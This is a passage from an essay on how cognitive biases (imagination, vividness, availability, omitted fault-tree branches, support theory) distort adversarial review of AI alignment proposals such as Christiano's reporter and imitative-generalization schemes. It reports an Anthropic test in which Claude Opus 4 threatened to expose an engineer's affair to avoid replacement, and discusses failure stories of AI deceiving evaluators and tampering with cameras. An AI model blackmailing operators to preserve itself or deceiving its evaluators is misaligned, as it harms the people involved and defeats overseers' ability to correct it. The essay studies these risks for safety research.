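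A reviewer may be asking whether a failure can happen at all or how likely it is, and the same mistake can matter for one question and not the other. Suppose a coherent story about how a proposal could fail has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming true, but its details lead reviewers to put the chance at 1 in 20. A reviewer who accepts risks of up to 1 percent will wrongly reject the proposal. A reviewer who rejects any proposal that could fail this way will be right to reject it, despite making the same overestimate. If the story contains an unnoticed contradiction, it can't come true, and both reviewers will be wrong to reject the proposal because of it.

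Overestimating a story's probability harms worst-case review only if it also makes reviewers miss incoherence in the story. This could happen because a story that feels likely may convince reviewers sooner, so they stop asking questions after examining fewer of its parts. Reviewers also have to assume temporarily that the story is true in order to examine it, and doing so can itself make them believe it more.

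Remembering that opposite stories can both fit the known facts can help a reviewer distinguish consistency from likelihood. Christiano and colleagues worried that a powerful AI might understand the world through concepts people have no words for, but they also considered it plausible that its concepts would be familiar. Both stories were consistent with what they knew, but at most one can be more likely than not.

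### What surviving scrutiny is worth

Bayes' theorem gives a way to work out how much a reviewer should believe a story that has survived questioning. Let *p* be the reviewer's belief beforehand that the story is coherent, *c* the share of coherent stories that survive scrutiny, and *i* the share of incoherent stories that survive it. Then:

P(coherent, given that it survived) = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*i*)

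Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer gives a story a 0.5 probability of being coherent, and that 90 percent of coherent stories pass the reviewer's questioning. If the questioning is careful and only 30 percent of incoherent stories pass, then a pass should raise the probability to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 0.75. If the questioning is careless and 80 percent of incoherent stories pass, it should rise only to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 0.53.

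Of 100 stories, half of them coherent, the careful reviewer accepts 45 coherent stories and 15 incoherent ones. The careless reviewer accepts the same 45 and 40 incoherent ones. If each story is the only objection to a different proposal, the careless reviewer wrongly rejects 40 proposals instead of 15. A reviewer who questions carelessly but believes each accepted story as much as careful questioning would justify is too harsh on the proposals. The reviewer couldn't tell this from the experience of reviewing, because with either kind of questioning, every question about an accepted story has been given an answer.

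A question is useful to the extent that it is harder to answer for an incoherent story than for a coherent one, so asking more questions doesn't necessarily help. If someone asks when the cameras fail, the answer "in the third week" could be added to any story. Asking how the system gains access to the cameras is better, because some answers would conflict with how the cameras work.

In one round of the vault game, the builder proposed AI assistants that would help people do science and so come to understand whatever the predictive model had learned. The breaker replied that training might pick up some knowledge far more efficiently than any scientific process could, assisted or not. Christiano and colleagues thought this looked plausible, at least on the surface, and allowed that a builder might someday refute it. But they didn't see how the builder could catch a contradiction in the answers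 of a breaker who simply said "no" whenever asked whether people could learn the missing fact in a given way. That breaker will survive this line of questioning whether or not the claim is true, so *c* and *i* are nearly equal and the reviewer's confidence should barely change. An argument for why the knowledge is out of reach would give the builder something to dispute.

Reviewers can also be too strict. Suppose another reviewer dismisses anything that sounds odd and passes only 60 percent of coherent stories and 20 percent of incoherent ones. Belief in a surviving story is again 0.75, as with the careful reviewer. But this reviewer throws out 20 of the 50 coherent stories instead of 5, and each of those 20 is a real way to fail that the review has missed. Confidence in the surviving stories can therefore be entirely justified even when the review misses too many ways to fail.

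Researchers haven't measured these rates for alignment reviewers, but there are figures for people looking for contradictions in fiction. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025) used AI models to rewrite short stories so that a later part contradicted a fact from the opening, and human annotators confirmed the contradictions. Nine undergraduates majoring in English then read 50 stories, some altered and some not, with three readers for each story and a bonus for accuracy. They caught 64 percent of the flawed stories. When they reported a flaw, they were right 84 percent of the time.

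Those figures and the readers' overall accuracy of 76 percent imply that the readers also accepted about 88 percent of the sound stories. If a story starts with a 0.5 probability of being sound, these readers' acceptance would raise that to about 0.71, close to the careful reviewer's 0.75. But the task was easier than adversarial review. The stories in the collection averaged about 730 words, the readers knew what kind of flaw to look for, and the relevant facts were mostly on the page, whereas a contradiction in a failure story may depend on a fact about computer hardware that the reviewer doesn't know.

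Sclar and colleagues found that the readers' mistakes usually came from overlooking details. They also noted that the number of possible contradictions grows at least with the square of a story's length. Five claims make 10 pairs to compare, and 20 claims make 190. A longer story therefore offers more chances to find a contradiction, but a reviewer with a fixed amount of time will check a smaller share of the pairs. Added detail can make a contradiction easier to miss even if nobody finds the detail persuasive.

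### A failure story that broke and was repaired

Christiano gave an example in which the check worked. His third candidate, imitative generalization, would search for a model of the world that a person can understand. The person, perhaps with help from AI assistants, would have to find the model plausible and be able to use it to predict the next part of a video. The hope is that someone who understands the model can also see whether a plan tampers with the cameras.

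His story of how this could fail went as follows:

1. The AI learns to model the world in terms of atoms, and predicts what people will do by simulating the atoms they are made of.
2. The simulation includes the computer that stores the camera data, and the AI learns to read the data straight off the simulated machine. It learns nothing explicit about how atoms relate to things like people.
3. A model that lets a person predict the video has to include all the facts about atoms. Adding facts about people makes the model less probable to begin with, by the conjunction rule, and doesn't improve its predictions. The search therefore leaves them out.

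The person ends up with a model that predicts the video perfectly and doesn't mention anything they care about.

After a little inspection, Christiano found that the story was impossible. The computer running the AI is part of the world, so a full simulation running on that computer would have to include every atom of it, which no machine can do. He could see the problem only when he considered what the simulation would have to contain, not from the abstract claim that an AI might use "a low-level model". This is good evidence that detail can expose a contradiction, even to the person who wrote the story.

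But Christiano then described a new version of the failure. He reasoned that the AI would have to treat some parts of the world in a rough, high-level way, but could still use concepts that were lower-level than human ones, or alien, and the person would face the same difficulty. He thought this repaired story could probably happen, but allowed that further work might turn up other contradictions. A few months later, Christiano and colleagues used a version of it, called "ontology mismatch", as an argument against imitative generalization. In that version, the model that predicts best contains no familiar concepts such as "diamond" and "robber". It might instead keep the words but change their meanings, which would be worse if nobody noticed.

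The repair could count in the method's favor. Because of the contradiction, the new story drops the specific claim that the AI simulates everything atom by atom, and assumes only a mismatch between the AI's concepts and ours. The original may have been a clumsy illustration of a real problem, in which case finding the flaw led Christiano to state the problem better.

But the repaired story needs a claim that the first story didn't. In the first story, facts about people could never improve the AI's predictions of the video, because the atoms already determined everything. Once the AI has to rely on rough, high-level concepts, facts about people might improve its predictions, in which case the search would tend to keep them. The new story therefore has to claim that alien concepts would predict the video at least as well. That may be true, but the case for the first story doesn't establish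 it.

A breaker might also always be able to rescue a story this way. When a contradiction turns up, the breaker switches to a vaguer version, which is harder to contradict. If a breaker could find a consistent-looking repair 95 percent of the time when the general failure is real and 90 percent of the time when it isn't, a successful repair would raise belief in the failure from 0.5 to only about 0.51. Each further attempt also gives a mistaken story another chance to pass.

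Imitative generalization can't settle which of these is closer to the truth, because it is one case and the failure survived. The most informative cases would be those where a contradiction ruled out a whole family of stories and the breaker gave up. Christiano said that he sometimes backtracks when details conflict, but his worked examples don't include a case where he abandoned the underlying worry. Until such cases are on record, the example supports only a fairly narrow conclusion, that detail can test a particular version of a failure. A reviewer should question a repaired story from the beginning, without giving it credit for scrutiny that the earlier version failed.

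### Simple models and messy ones

Critics of Christiano's stories objected that real neural networks don't simulate physics or deduce conclusions from a list of axioms. Christiano agreed that their thinking would not be so simple, but replied that capable models would probably do something like simulation or deduction at least some of the time. He doubted that a technique that fails on simple thinking would work on complicated thinking, because he hadn't seen any proposal that relied on complexity to succeed. A bigger and messier model is more likely to contain some part with a desirable property, such as a neuron that people can interpret, but less likely to have that property in every part.

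This is a strong reply under the worst-case standard, where a proposal fails if it fails on the simple model, and that model only has to be consistent. The reply also deals with one kind of unrealistic story, since Christiano would reject a story whose model was too weak to be useful.

Under the probability standard the reply is weaker. Nobody has yet proposed a method that benefits from messiness, but someone still could, and a reviewer who considers only simple models might reject it. Christiano and colleagues also thought that messiness could change when a problem appears. As a caricature, they imagined a technique that fails once a simple model has a billion parameters but keeps working on a realistic one until it has a trillion. A worst-case reviewer can ignore that difference because the technique fails either way, but it matters to a developer who needs something that works on next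 year's system. A failure story about a simple model gives the developer very little information about the size at which the technique would fail on a realistic one.

### Ruling stories out by assumption

A builder who can't find a contradiction in a story can instead rule it out by assuming that the world doesn't work as the story describes. Christiano allows this when he has run out of candidates. His example is the strategy-stealing assumption, roughly that people with aligned AI could copy whatever strategy an unaligned AI might use to gain influence.

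Some assumptions of this kind are hard to object to. Christiano and colleagues set aside a reporter that answers every question correctly unless the year is 2022, in which case it answers "banana". Such a reporter is logically possible, but they expected ordinary techniques that discourage needlessly complicated models to prevent it. Without exclusions like this, a breaker could defeat every proposal by inventing arbitrary exceptions.

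Builders may add an assumption when they most want to dismiss a story. Filling in details mostly risks making review too harsh, but the freedom to add assumptions can make it too lax. Christiano's safeguard is to state the assumption openly and explain why the unrealistic part of the story means the failure shouldn't count against the proposal. The proposal then passes only if the assumption holds, and other people can ask whether it does.

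Under the procedure in *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to arguing that an advanced AI system is safe, developers must justify their claims about the setting in which the system will operate before they deploy it. One such claim is that nobody can steal the model's weights. Suppose a safety method has a 1 percent chance of failing if the claim is true, and the claim has a 90 percent chance of being true. If the method always fails when the claim is false, its overall chance of failing is 0.9 × 1 percent + 0.1 × 100 percent, or 10.9 percent. A reviewer who discards the failure stories that the claim rules out, and then forgets that the claim might be false, will report 1 percent.

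## Imagination, vividness and availability

To check a failure story for contradictions, a reviewer has to suppose it is true and picture how events would unfold. Psychologists have found that imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely, even when the person learns nothing new about it. They have also studied whether vivid writing and memorable examples have a similar effect.

These three influences are easy to confuse. Imagination is something a reader does with a story, vividness is a quality of the writing, and availability depends on what the reader already remembers. A reviewer can spend hours imagining a story written in dry prose, and a famous incident can make a badly told story more believable.

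### Supposing that something has happened

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. In the first, conducted before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Those who imagined a Carter victory rated his chances higher than those who imagined a Ford victory. In the second, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record.

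Carroll also asked some participants to explain the outcome they had imagined, but this did not further change how likely they judged it to be. Earlier researchers had thought that explaining an event makes it seem more likely because people construct causes for it. Carroll's result suggests that imagining the event is enough to produce the effect.

Imagining also affects what people expect for themselves. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 1985) describes experiments by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter from 1982. People who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that the event could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe when they later had the chance.

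A breaker may go over the same failure story many times. Szpunar and Schacter (2013), in *Get Real*, tested how repeatedly imagining an event affects how plausible it seems. Thirty students listed people, places and objects they knew. The researchers combined these at random, and the students imagined a positive, negative or neutral encounter involving each combination. The next day, the students imagined some of the encounters once and others four times, then rated the plausibility of each from 1 to 5.

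| Type of encounter | Imagined once | Imagined four times |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| Negative | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 |

The small rise for neutral encounters could easily have been chance. Emotional encounters seemed less plausible than neutral ones at first, but the difference had disappeared after four repetitions. The initial difference was probably reasonable, because when Szpunar and Schacter asked half the students about their next five years, those students expected 18 percent of their daily experiences to be negative and 44 percent to be neutral.

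The students also reported more detail in the encounters they had imagined four times, although the researchers had told them not to add any. Those whose plausibility ratings rose most tended to report the largest increases in detail, ease of imagining and emotional arousal. The correlation was strongest for arousal (0.59), followed by ease (0.42) and detail (0.38). Szpunar and Schacter cautioned that these correlations can't show which change caused which.

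A later experiment, *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events*, found a similar rise, from 2.60 to 2.93. The changes are modest, and students still rated even the encounters they had imagined four times just below the middle of the scale. They were also picturing themselves with people they knew, which is quite different from picturing a neural network. But a story that ends with people losing control of an AI system is also emotional, and a breaker might work on it for weeks. If the effect carries over, the breaker will end up more convinced than a colleague who hears the story once, even if neither has found any new evidence for it.

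### What a breaker has to assume

Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed studies in which people became more confident that a possibility was true after explaining or imagining it. He argued that they temporarily assume the hypothesis is true and assess how plausibly it can account for the evidence. This assumption changes how they see the problem, how they weigh evidence and what information they look for. Their confidence in the hypothesis grows at the expense of alternatives that may be just as good. On this view, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true will increase their confidence in it.

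A breaker's task is of this kind. In the vault game, the breaker supposes that training has produced the bad reporter, then checks whether that is consistent with everything the developers would observe. It is consistent, because the bad reporter would answer the easy questions correctly and score well in training.

The facts fit the honest reporter equally well, so a reviewer who began with even odds should still have even odds. But a reviewer who has spent an hour assuming the bad reporter has seen one fact after another fit that assumption, and may not have checked whether the same facts fit the alternative. A consistency check only requires that the facts fit the story, so a reviewer who starts to feel that this fit supports the story is making a mistake.

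The builder does the same for the other side when describing how training leads to an honest reporter, so the result may depend on who speaks first. *Inflation of Conditional Predictions* (Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork, 2006) cites an experiment by Hoch in which people wrote reasons why an event might happen and reasons why it might not. Their judgments leaned toward whichever side they considered first. A reviewer who hears the failure story before learning how the method is supposed to work might similarly lean toward the breaker.

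Koriat and his coauthors studied how people judge the likelihood of one thing given another, a type of judgment that appears in nearly every failure story. They showed 30 students 45 pairs of Hebrew words. For each pair, the students estimated what percentage of people, given the first word, would name the second as their first association. Every student overestimated. The average estimate was 49.6 percent, and the true average was 9.4 percent.

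A weak connection was enough to produce most of the error. The students overestimated by about 8 percentage points when nobody in the reference data had given the second word, and by almost 58 points when about 4 percent had, which was slightly more than for the most strongly connected pairs.

Koriat and colleagues think that naming an outcome draws attention to whatever in the starting condition supports it. Naming a different outcome draws attention to different features, so several outcomes can each seem likely even when only one can occur. For example, a reviewer asked whether an AI that has learned to seek high ratings will tamper with the cameras remembers that tampering would raise the ratings. If asked instead whether the AI will learn to do its job well, the reviewer may remember that good work raises ratings too. A reviewer who hears only the breaker's question about tampering will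 think only of how tampering raises ratings.

The students were guessing what other people would say, so the result doesn't show that steps in a failure story also seem five times too likely. But the mechanism isn't specific to words, and the inflation persisted when the researchers prompted participants to consider other outcomes.

### Failures that are hard to picture

Imagining an outcome can also make it seem less likely, if it is hard to picture. Sherman and colleagues had students read about a disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some read about symptoms that were easy to picture, such as headaches and muscle aches, while others read about symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver and a vague sense of disorientation. Compared with students who only read the description, those who imagined having the easy symptoms thought they were more likely to catch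 the disease, and those who tried to imagine the hard ones thought they were less likely to catch it.

This fits the explanation Carroll favored, that people judge an outcome by how easily they can imagine it. It fits less well with Koehler's claim that treating a hypothesis as true is sufficient to raise confidence in it. Perhaps people who can't picture an outcome never really suppose that it is true, or they suppose it and find that it explains the evidence poorly. Either way, asking someone to imagine a failure doesn't always help the breaker.

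The camera story, in which guards watch a screen that shows a diamond while a thief carries it away, is easy to picture. Ontology mismatch, in which an AI's concepts don't correspond to human ones, is much harder to picture. People can't picture the world through concepts they don't have, and any example clear enough to picture uses familiar concepts. If the result about the disease applies here, reviewers who try to imagine this failure could end up believing in it less than if they had only read a one-sentence description.

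Sometimes that loss of belief is justified, as it was for Christiano's story about an AI simulating every atom. An incoherent story should be hard to imagine in full, but a coherent one can be just as hard if the reader doesn't know enough about neural networks or if no human could follow what the system is doing. The reader can't tell from the difficulty alone which of these is the cause.

The same uncertainty affects what reviewers conclude when they can't find a failure story. Each failed attempt is some evidence that the method is sound, but the difficulty of imagining a failure may reassure reviewers more than the search justifies. Shah kept his template even though he usually couldn't fill it in for overseers with strong AI help. A reviewer who took the same difficulty as a sign of safety would be more likely to approve a bad proposal.

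### Vivid writing

In the studies of the conjunction fallacy, the longer statement made an additional claim. A writer can make a story more vivid without adding any claims, for example by replacing "the system deceived its evaluators" with "the system lied to the people watching it". *Beyond the Obvious* (Pham, Meyvis and Zhou, 2000) describes vivid information as concrete, rich in emotion and likely to provoke mental images. Experiments provide only weak support for the intuition that such writing is more convincing.

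Taylor and Thompson reviewed the laboratory studies in 1982 and concluded that the effect of vividness was "weak if existent at all". Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, agreed that vividness often makes no difference to people's attitudes, and added that it can make attitudes either more or less favorable.

Blondé and Girandola (2016) later combined the results of 43 experiments with 7,575 participants in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*. Vivid messages changed attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations more than plain ones, and changed what people intended to do by 0.39 more. With an effect of 0.31, the average person who received the vivid message was more persuaded than about 62 percent of those who received the plain one, compared with 50 percent if vividness had no effect. When the researchers removed outlying studies, the effects fell to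 0.17 and 0.22.

Even these figures may be too high. Blondé and Girandola left out studies that reported a nonsignificant result without giving the averages, which probably raised the figures. Smaller studies also appeared to report larger effects, although a statistical test for this pattern fell just short of significance. Nearly all the experiments concerned health advice or products for sale, and they measured attitudes and intentions. A vivid story can make a person dislike a technology more without making the story's events seem any more likely.

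The effect on attitudes was smaller when the topic was negative, as it is in a failure story. In one experiment, people who heard a concrete version of an editorial agreed with it less than people who heard an abstract version, and the experimenters suggested that the vivid material had distracted them from the argument. A breaker who describes the glow of the monitors and the guards' coffee may distract readers in the same way.

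Blondé and Girandola also describe two experiments in which vividness led people to rate a message as more persuasive but didn't change their attitudes. A reviewer who reads a gripping failure story may similarly assume that it has swayed the rest of the group, and discount their objections to the proposal when they are objecting to the argument.

In four studies of decisions, Pham and colleagues found that people with more vivid mental imagery were often less influenced by vivid information than other people were. They relied more on information that seemed less obvious, which helps when looking for a contradiction. Leaving such people out of a review group would therefore not protect it from being swayed by vivid details.

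The research on vividness therefore gives little reason to expect that colorful prose will lead reviewers to reject many proposals. A breaker probably gains more by getting reviewers to imagine the failure themselves, and a plain description can do that as well as a colorful one.

### What people remember

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit Tversky and Kahneman named the availability heuristic in 1973. More English words have R as their third letter than as their first, but most people guess the opposite, because words that begin with R are easier to recall. The heuristic usually works, since common things are generally easier to remember, but it fails when something other than frequency makes an example memorable.

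Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues applied the idea to causes of death in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978). They asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organization, which of two causes killed more Americans. Stroke killed 85 percent more people than all accidents, yet only 20 percent of the students and 23 percent of the League members chose stroke. The students also thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, which in fact killed about 20 times as many.

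Lichtenstein and colleagues then examined 184 days of the local newspaper. Homicide caused 23 percent fewer deaths than suicide, but the newspaper reported 9.6 times as many homicide deaths and gave them 15 times as much space. It reported no deaths from diabetes or breast cancer. The researchers suggested that unrepresentative news coverage had distorted people's judgments. When they explained this to another group of students and told them to guard against it, the students did no better.

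This became one of the best-known findings about how people perceive risk. Yudkowsky cited it in his 2008 book chapter, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, along with a follow-up study of two newspapers. In that study, errors in people's estimates correlated with selective reporting at 0.85 and 0.89.

Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, cast doubt on half of the finding. He reanalyzed the 1978 data together with similar studies from Germany and Switzerland. In all three countries, the media exaggerated dramatic causes of death compared with quiet ones, but only the American participants of 1978 made the same error in their estimates. With the three studies combined, the data were about seven times as likely if people had no such bias as if they did.

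Participants' estimates in Pachur's study followed what they remembered from their own social circles much more closely than what they had seen in the media. Pachur concluded that people don't simply use whatever comes to mind, and may discount examples when they doubt the source. Gardiner and Allan, in *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death*, report that chronic diseases cause 70 percent of US deaths but that homicide and terrorism overshadow them in the news. Pachur's results suggest that readers correct for some of this imbalance.

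Alignment reviewers who train models have their own experience of AI failures, such as a model that exploits an error in its scoring code, and they hear about others from colleagues. These failures may influence them more than anything in the newspapers. But nobody has firsthand experience of an AI system escaping human control, so a reviewer who looks for examples of that will find only experiments, news reports and fiction.

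### Events without precedent

When nothing like an event has happened before, people have no examples to recall and may conclude that it is hardly worth considering. Yudkowsky's chapter gives the example of people who live on flood plains, who often refuse to buy flood insurance even when it costs far less than the risk would justify. The geographer Robert Kates wrote in 1962 that they seemed "very much prisoners of their experience". They had trouble imagining floods that had never occurred, and the recent floods they remembered seemed to set an upper limit on the losses they worried about.

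Dams and levees reduce the number of floods, and people who stop seeing floods take fewer precautions. When a flood does break through, it causes much more damage. Yudkowsky cites research that found average yearly damage rose after people built these defenses. He suggests that people may similarly underestimate the risk of human extinction because humanity has never experienced it.

The parallel with AI is an inference, but a fairly direct one. Developers regularly find and fix failures that do limited harm, and someone who has seen hundreds of these may come to treat them as a guide to how bad a failure can be. A safety method that removes the small failures would also remove the reminders that systems can fail. The absence of a catastrophe so far is evidence about the systems people have already used, but much weaker evidence about the more capable systems that are the main subject of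 adversarial review.

When people have no experience of an event, they can draw on fiction to judge how likely it is. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "good-story bias": if films and novels shape people's sense of which futures are realistic, people will overestimate the probability of futures that make good stories. Audiences have often watched heroes defeat an army of robots, but they have rarely seen a film in which humanity dies out without warning and nothing replaces it. Bostrom thought this kind of extinction could be much more probable than the robot war. He proposed giving less credence to dramatic scenarios and more to boring ones, and noted that this might raise one's estimate of the total risk.

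Bostrom argued this but didn't test it. If people discount fiction the way Pachur's participants seemed to discount the news, the bias could be small. Resembling a film could even make a failure story seem less plausible, because a reader who notices the resemblance may dismiss the story as science fiction.

### Which AI failures gain belief

These findings suggest that reviewers will more readily believe a failure that resembles a familiar plot, a famous example or an incident they know about than one that is abstract or has no precedent. This is an inference from research on elections, diseases and floods.

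A test that the AI company Anthropic reported in May 2025 shows how the difference could arise. Its model Claude Opus 4 acted as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84 percent of runs even when the emails said the new system was more capable and shared Claude's values. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options.

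The test involved a secret, a threat and a machine acting to avoid being switched off. These details make it easy to picture and remember, which helps explain why news outlets reported it widely. A reviewer who later reads a failure story about an AI blackmailing its operators will think of the test immediately, but will probably not think of any incident when reading that an AI's concept of "diamond" differs slightly from the human one.

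The test should change a reviewer's mind somewhat, because it showed that a model would make threats under certain conditions. That is relevant to any proposal that gives a similar model access to private email. The test is much weaker evidence for the camera story, which involves no threats. A reviewer who finds the camera story more believable simply because both stories feature a scheming machine is treating the resemblance as evidence.

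Familiar examples can also affect a reviewer who follows Christiano's worst-case rule and ignores probabilities. A breaker has to think of a failure before anyone can check it for contradictions, and will probably start with failures that come to mind easily. After a widely reported case of blackmail, several breakers may spend their time on variations of it. The group's proposals will be well defended against blackmail, but the group may mistake this for a thorough search.

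Builders may respond to the same examples. Yudkowsky cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who complained that the US government was protecting particular targets against "movie-plot scenarios" of terrorism while taking resources from emergency services that could respond to any disaster. A builder who adds a safeguard for the cameras after hearing the camera story could be making a similar trade-off, if the same effort would have produced a check that catches many kinds of deception.

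When reviewers do estimate probabilities, the two tendencies can combine to reverse a choice between proposals. Suppose a reviewer accepts risks of up to 2 percent. One proposal has a 1 percent chance of failing in a way that resembles a film, and another has a 4 percent chance of failing in a way that nobody can easily picture. If the first failure seems three times as likely as it is because it is familiar, and the second seems a third as likely as it is because it is strange, the reviewer will estimate the risks at 3 percent and about 1.3 percent. The reviewer will then reject the first proposal and approve the second, even though the second is four times as likely to fail.

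## Failures left off the list

Besides strange failures, which may get too little weight, reviewers have to allow for failures that nobody has described. A written risk assessment usually covers these with a residual category such as "all other causes". Adversarial review rarely has one, but reviewers still judge how likely undescribed failures are when they decide how much it means that nobody can find a failure story. For example, when a proposal won one of ARC's prizes by surviving every published counterexample, how reassuring that was depended on how many counterexamples nobody had thought of yet.

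### The car that would not start

Engineers often organize possible failures in a fault tree, a diagram that divides the ways a system could fail into branches and sub-branches. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in a 2012 collection), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice missing branches.

In one study, students estimated how many of every 100 failures to start a car came from each branch of a fault tree, a diagram of possible causes. The full tree had six named branches, which were the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. A seventh branch covered all other problems. Other students did the same with a tree that lacked three of the named branches. They were told that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility. If they had fully allowed for the missing branches,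 they would have added those branches' entire share to "all other problems".

The figures are from *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), by the same researchers, which also gives results for professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience. The table's last column shows the rise in "all other problems" divided by the share that the missing branches had on the full tree.

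| Group and missing branches | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" needed on the short tree | "Other" actually given | Missing share that reached "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students (starting, ignition, mischief) | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| Students (battery, fuel, engine) | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Mechanics (starting, ignition, mischief) | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

People assigned the rest of the missing branches' share to the branches they could still see. For example, when the starting, ignition and mischief branches were missing, the students' average estimate for the battery rose from 26 to 43 percent.

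Slovic and his coauthors described the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. The mechanics did shift more of the missing share to "all other problems" than the students did, though the two groups had only 13 and 16 mechanics. They still left out more than half of that share, even though ignition trouble is an everyday part of their work.

The estimates here had to add up to 100, so an omission could only change how people divided the failures among causes. In a second study, people judged the overall likelihood of a starting failure, and those who saw a short tree judged it less likely than those who saw the full one. This result matters more for a safety review because it suggests that leaving failures off a list makes the whole system look safer.

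Two other findings receive less attention. Adding detail to the whole tree, or to some of its branches, had only small effects, but people judged a branch to be more important when it was presented as two. Decisions and Designs, a contractor, summarized the work for the US Defense Department in its *Advanced Decision Technology Program Annual Progress Report* (1977) and drew attention to what this meant for experts who build such trees. Their choice of what counts as one branch affects how important people think it is.

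If this applies to alignment proposals, a breaker gains little by adding sub-steps under "tampers with the cameras". Listing "tampers with the cameras" and "tampers with the stored footage" as separate failures should have more effect, even though one heading could cover both.

### Why the missing causes lose weight

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. The first was availability, meaning that people don't think of the missing causes and so have nothing to put under "all other problems". The second was ambiguity. A loose cable between the battery and the starter could belong to either branch, so someone whose tree has no starting branch might reasonably count it under the battery. The third was credibility. People might assume that a competent designer would have listed every important cause, and conclude that any missing cause is rare.

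To separate these explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied the credibility of the tree's cover story, watched people come up with causes of a fault, and had people sort causes into categories. Availability was a broad threat to the accuracy of such estimates. Ambiguity that the tree's designer couldn't remove made the error worse. Credibility explained none of the error, even though participants had clear expectations of what a credible tree should contain.

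This suggests that a review group may not solve the problem by warning people that a list is incomplete. A warning might have corrected participants if they had been trusting the designer. But a reviewer can fully accept that the list is incomplete and still be unable to think of anything specific to add.

Fox and Clemen described another influence in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005). They suggested that people start by giving every listed possibility an equal share of the probability and then adjust too little for what they know. Estimates therefore depend on how the possibilities are divided. This would explain why splitting a branch makes it seem more important, since the two halves start with two shares instead of one. In their five studies, the bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed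 it.

A tendency to give each entry an equal share can't fully explain the results with the car. On a tree with four entries, an equal share is 25 percent. The students gave "all other problems" 14 and 23 percent, when the full tree implied 47 and 61. Starting from 25 percent might have kept their estimates too low, but something else must have pushed them below 25. A plausible explanation is that the students didn't think of the missing causes.

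*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about a subject were less biased by omissions, though they still didn't adjust fully. An alignment researcher knows more about AI failures than a student knows about cars. But while the mechanics could have remembered ignition trouble from past repairs, a researcher can't remember a failure that nobody has ever described.

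### Support theory

Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general account of such effects in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can therefore receive different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence for it that a person has in mind. The judged probability that *A* is true and not *B* is:

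P(*A*, *B*) = s(*A*) / (s(*A*) + s(*B*))

Here s(*A*) is the support for *A* and s(*B*) is the support for the alternative. If a reviewer's support is 1 for "the proposal fails" and 4 for "the proposal works", the judged probability of failure is 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent.

The theory also includes an assumption about unpacking, which means replacing a general description with a list of specific ways the event could happen. If *A* is the same event as "*A*₁ or *A*₂", then:

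s(*A*) ≤ s(*A*₁ or *A*₂) ≤ s(*A*₁) + s(*A*₂)

Listing the specific ways an event could happen never reduces its support and often increases it. Judging each way separately and adding the results can increase it further. If the reviewer reads "the system deceives its evaluators, or a thief copies it, or it fails in some other way", the support for failure might rise from 1 to 2. With support for success still at 4, the judged probability of failure would then be 2/6, or about 33 percent. A builder can likewise describe several ways the method could succeed. If that raised the support for success from 4 to 6 while support for failure stayed at 1, the judged probability of failure would fall to 1/7, or about 14 percent.

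Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory by giving 59 hospital physicians a short description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of the physicians estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half saw three more diagnoses, including appendicitis, before "none of the above". Physicians given the short list assigned 50 percent to "none of the above". Those given the long list assigned a total of 69 percent to the three added diagnoses and what remained in "none of the above". The estimate for gastroenteritis was 31 percent with the short list and 16 percent with the long one.

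The researchers attribute the effect to both memory and attention. A list can remind people of possibilities they had forgotten, but it can also give extra weight to possibilities they already knew about. To show the second effect, they asked 52 expert physicians about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes: dying in the hospital, dying within a year of leaving, living one to ten years, or living longer than that. The physicians already knew that survival times vary, but their average estimates for the four outcomes added up to 164 percent instead of 100.

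When there were only two possibilities, the excess disappeared. Some medical students gave the same man a 78 percent chance of surviving his hospital stay, and others gave him a 21 percent chance of dying during it, for a total of 99 percent, as the formula predicts. Redelmeier and colleagues concluded that people overestimate specified possibilities and neglect unspecified ones, rather than overestimating any event they are asked about.

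Lists also affected a medical decision. The researchers described a journalist with a fever and headache to 148 medical students and told them that many diagnoses were possible. Thirty-two percent recommended a brain scan when the description named five possible diagnoses, compared with 20 percent when it named only sinusitis.

### Looking in the wrong place

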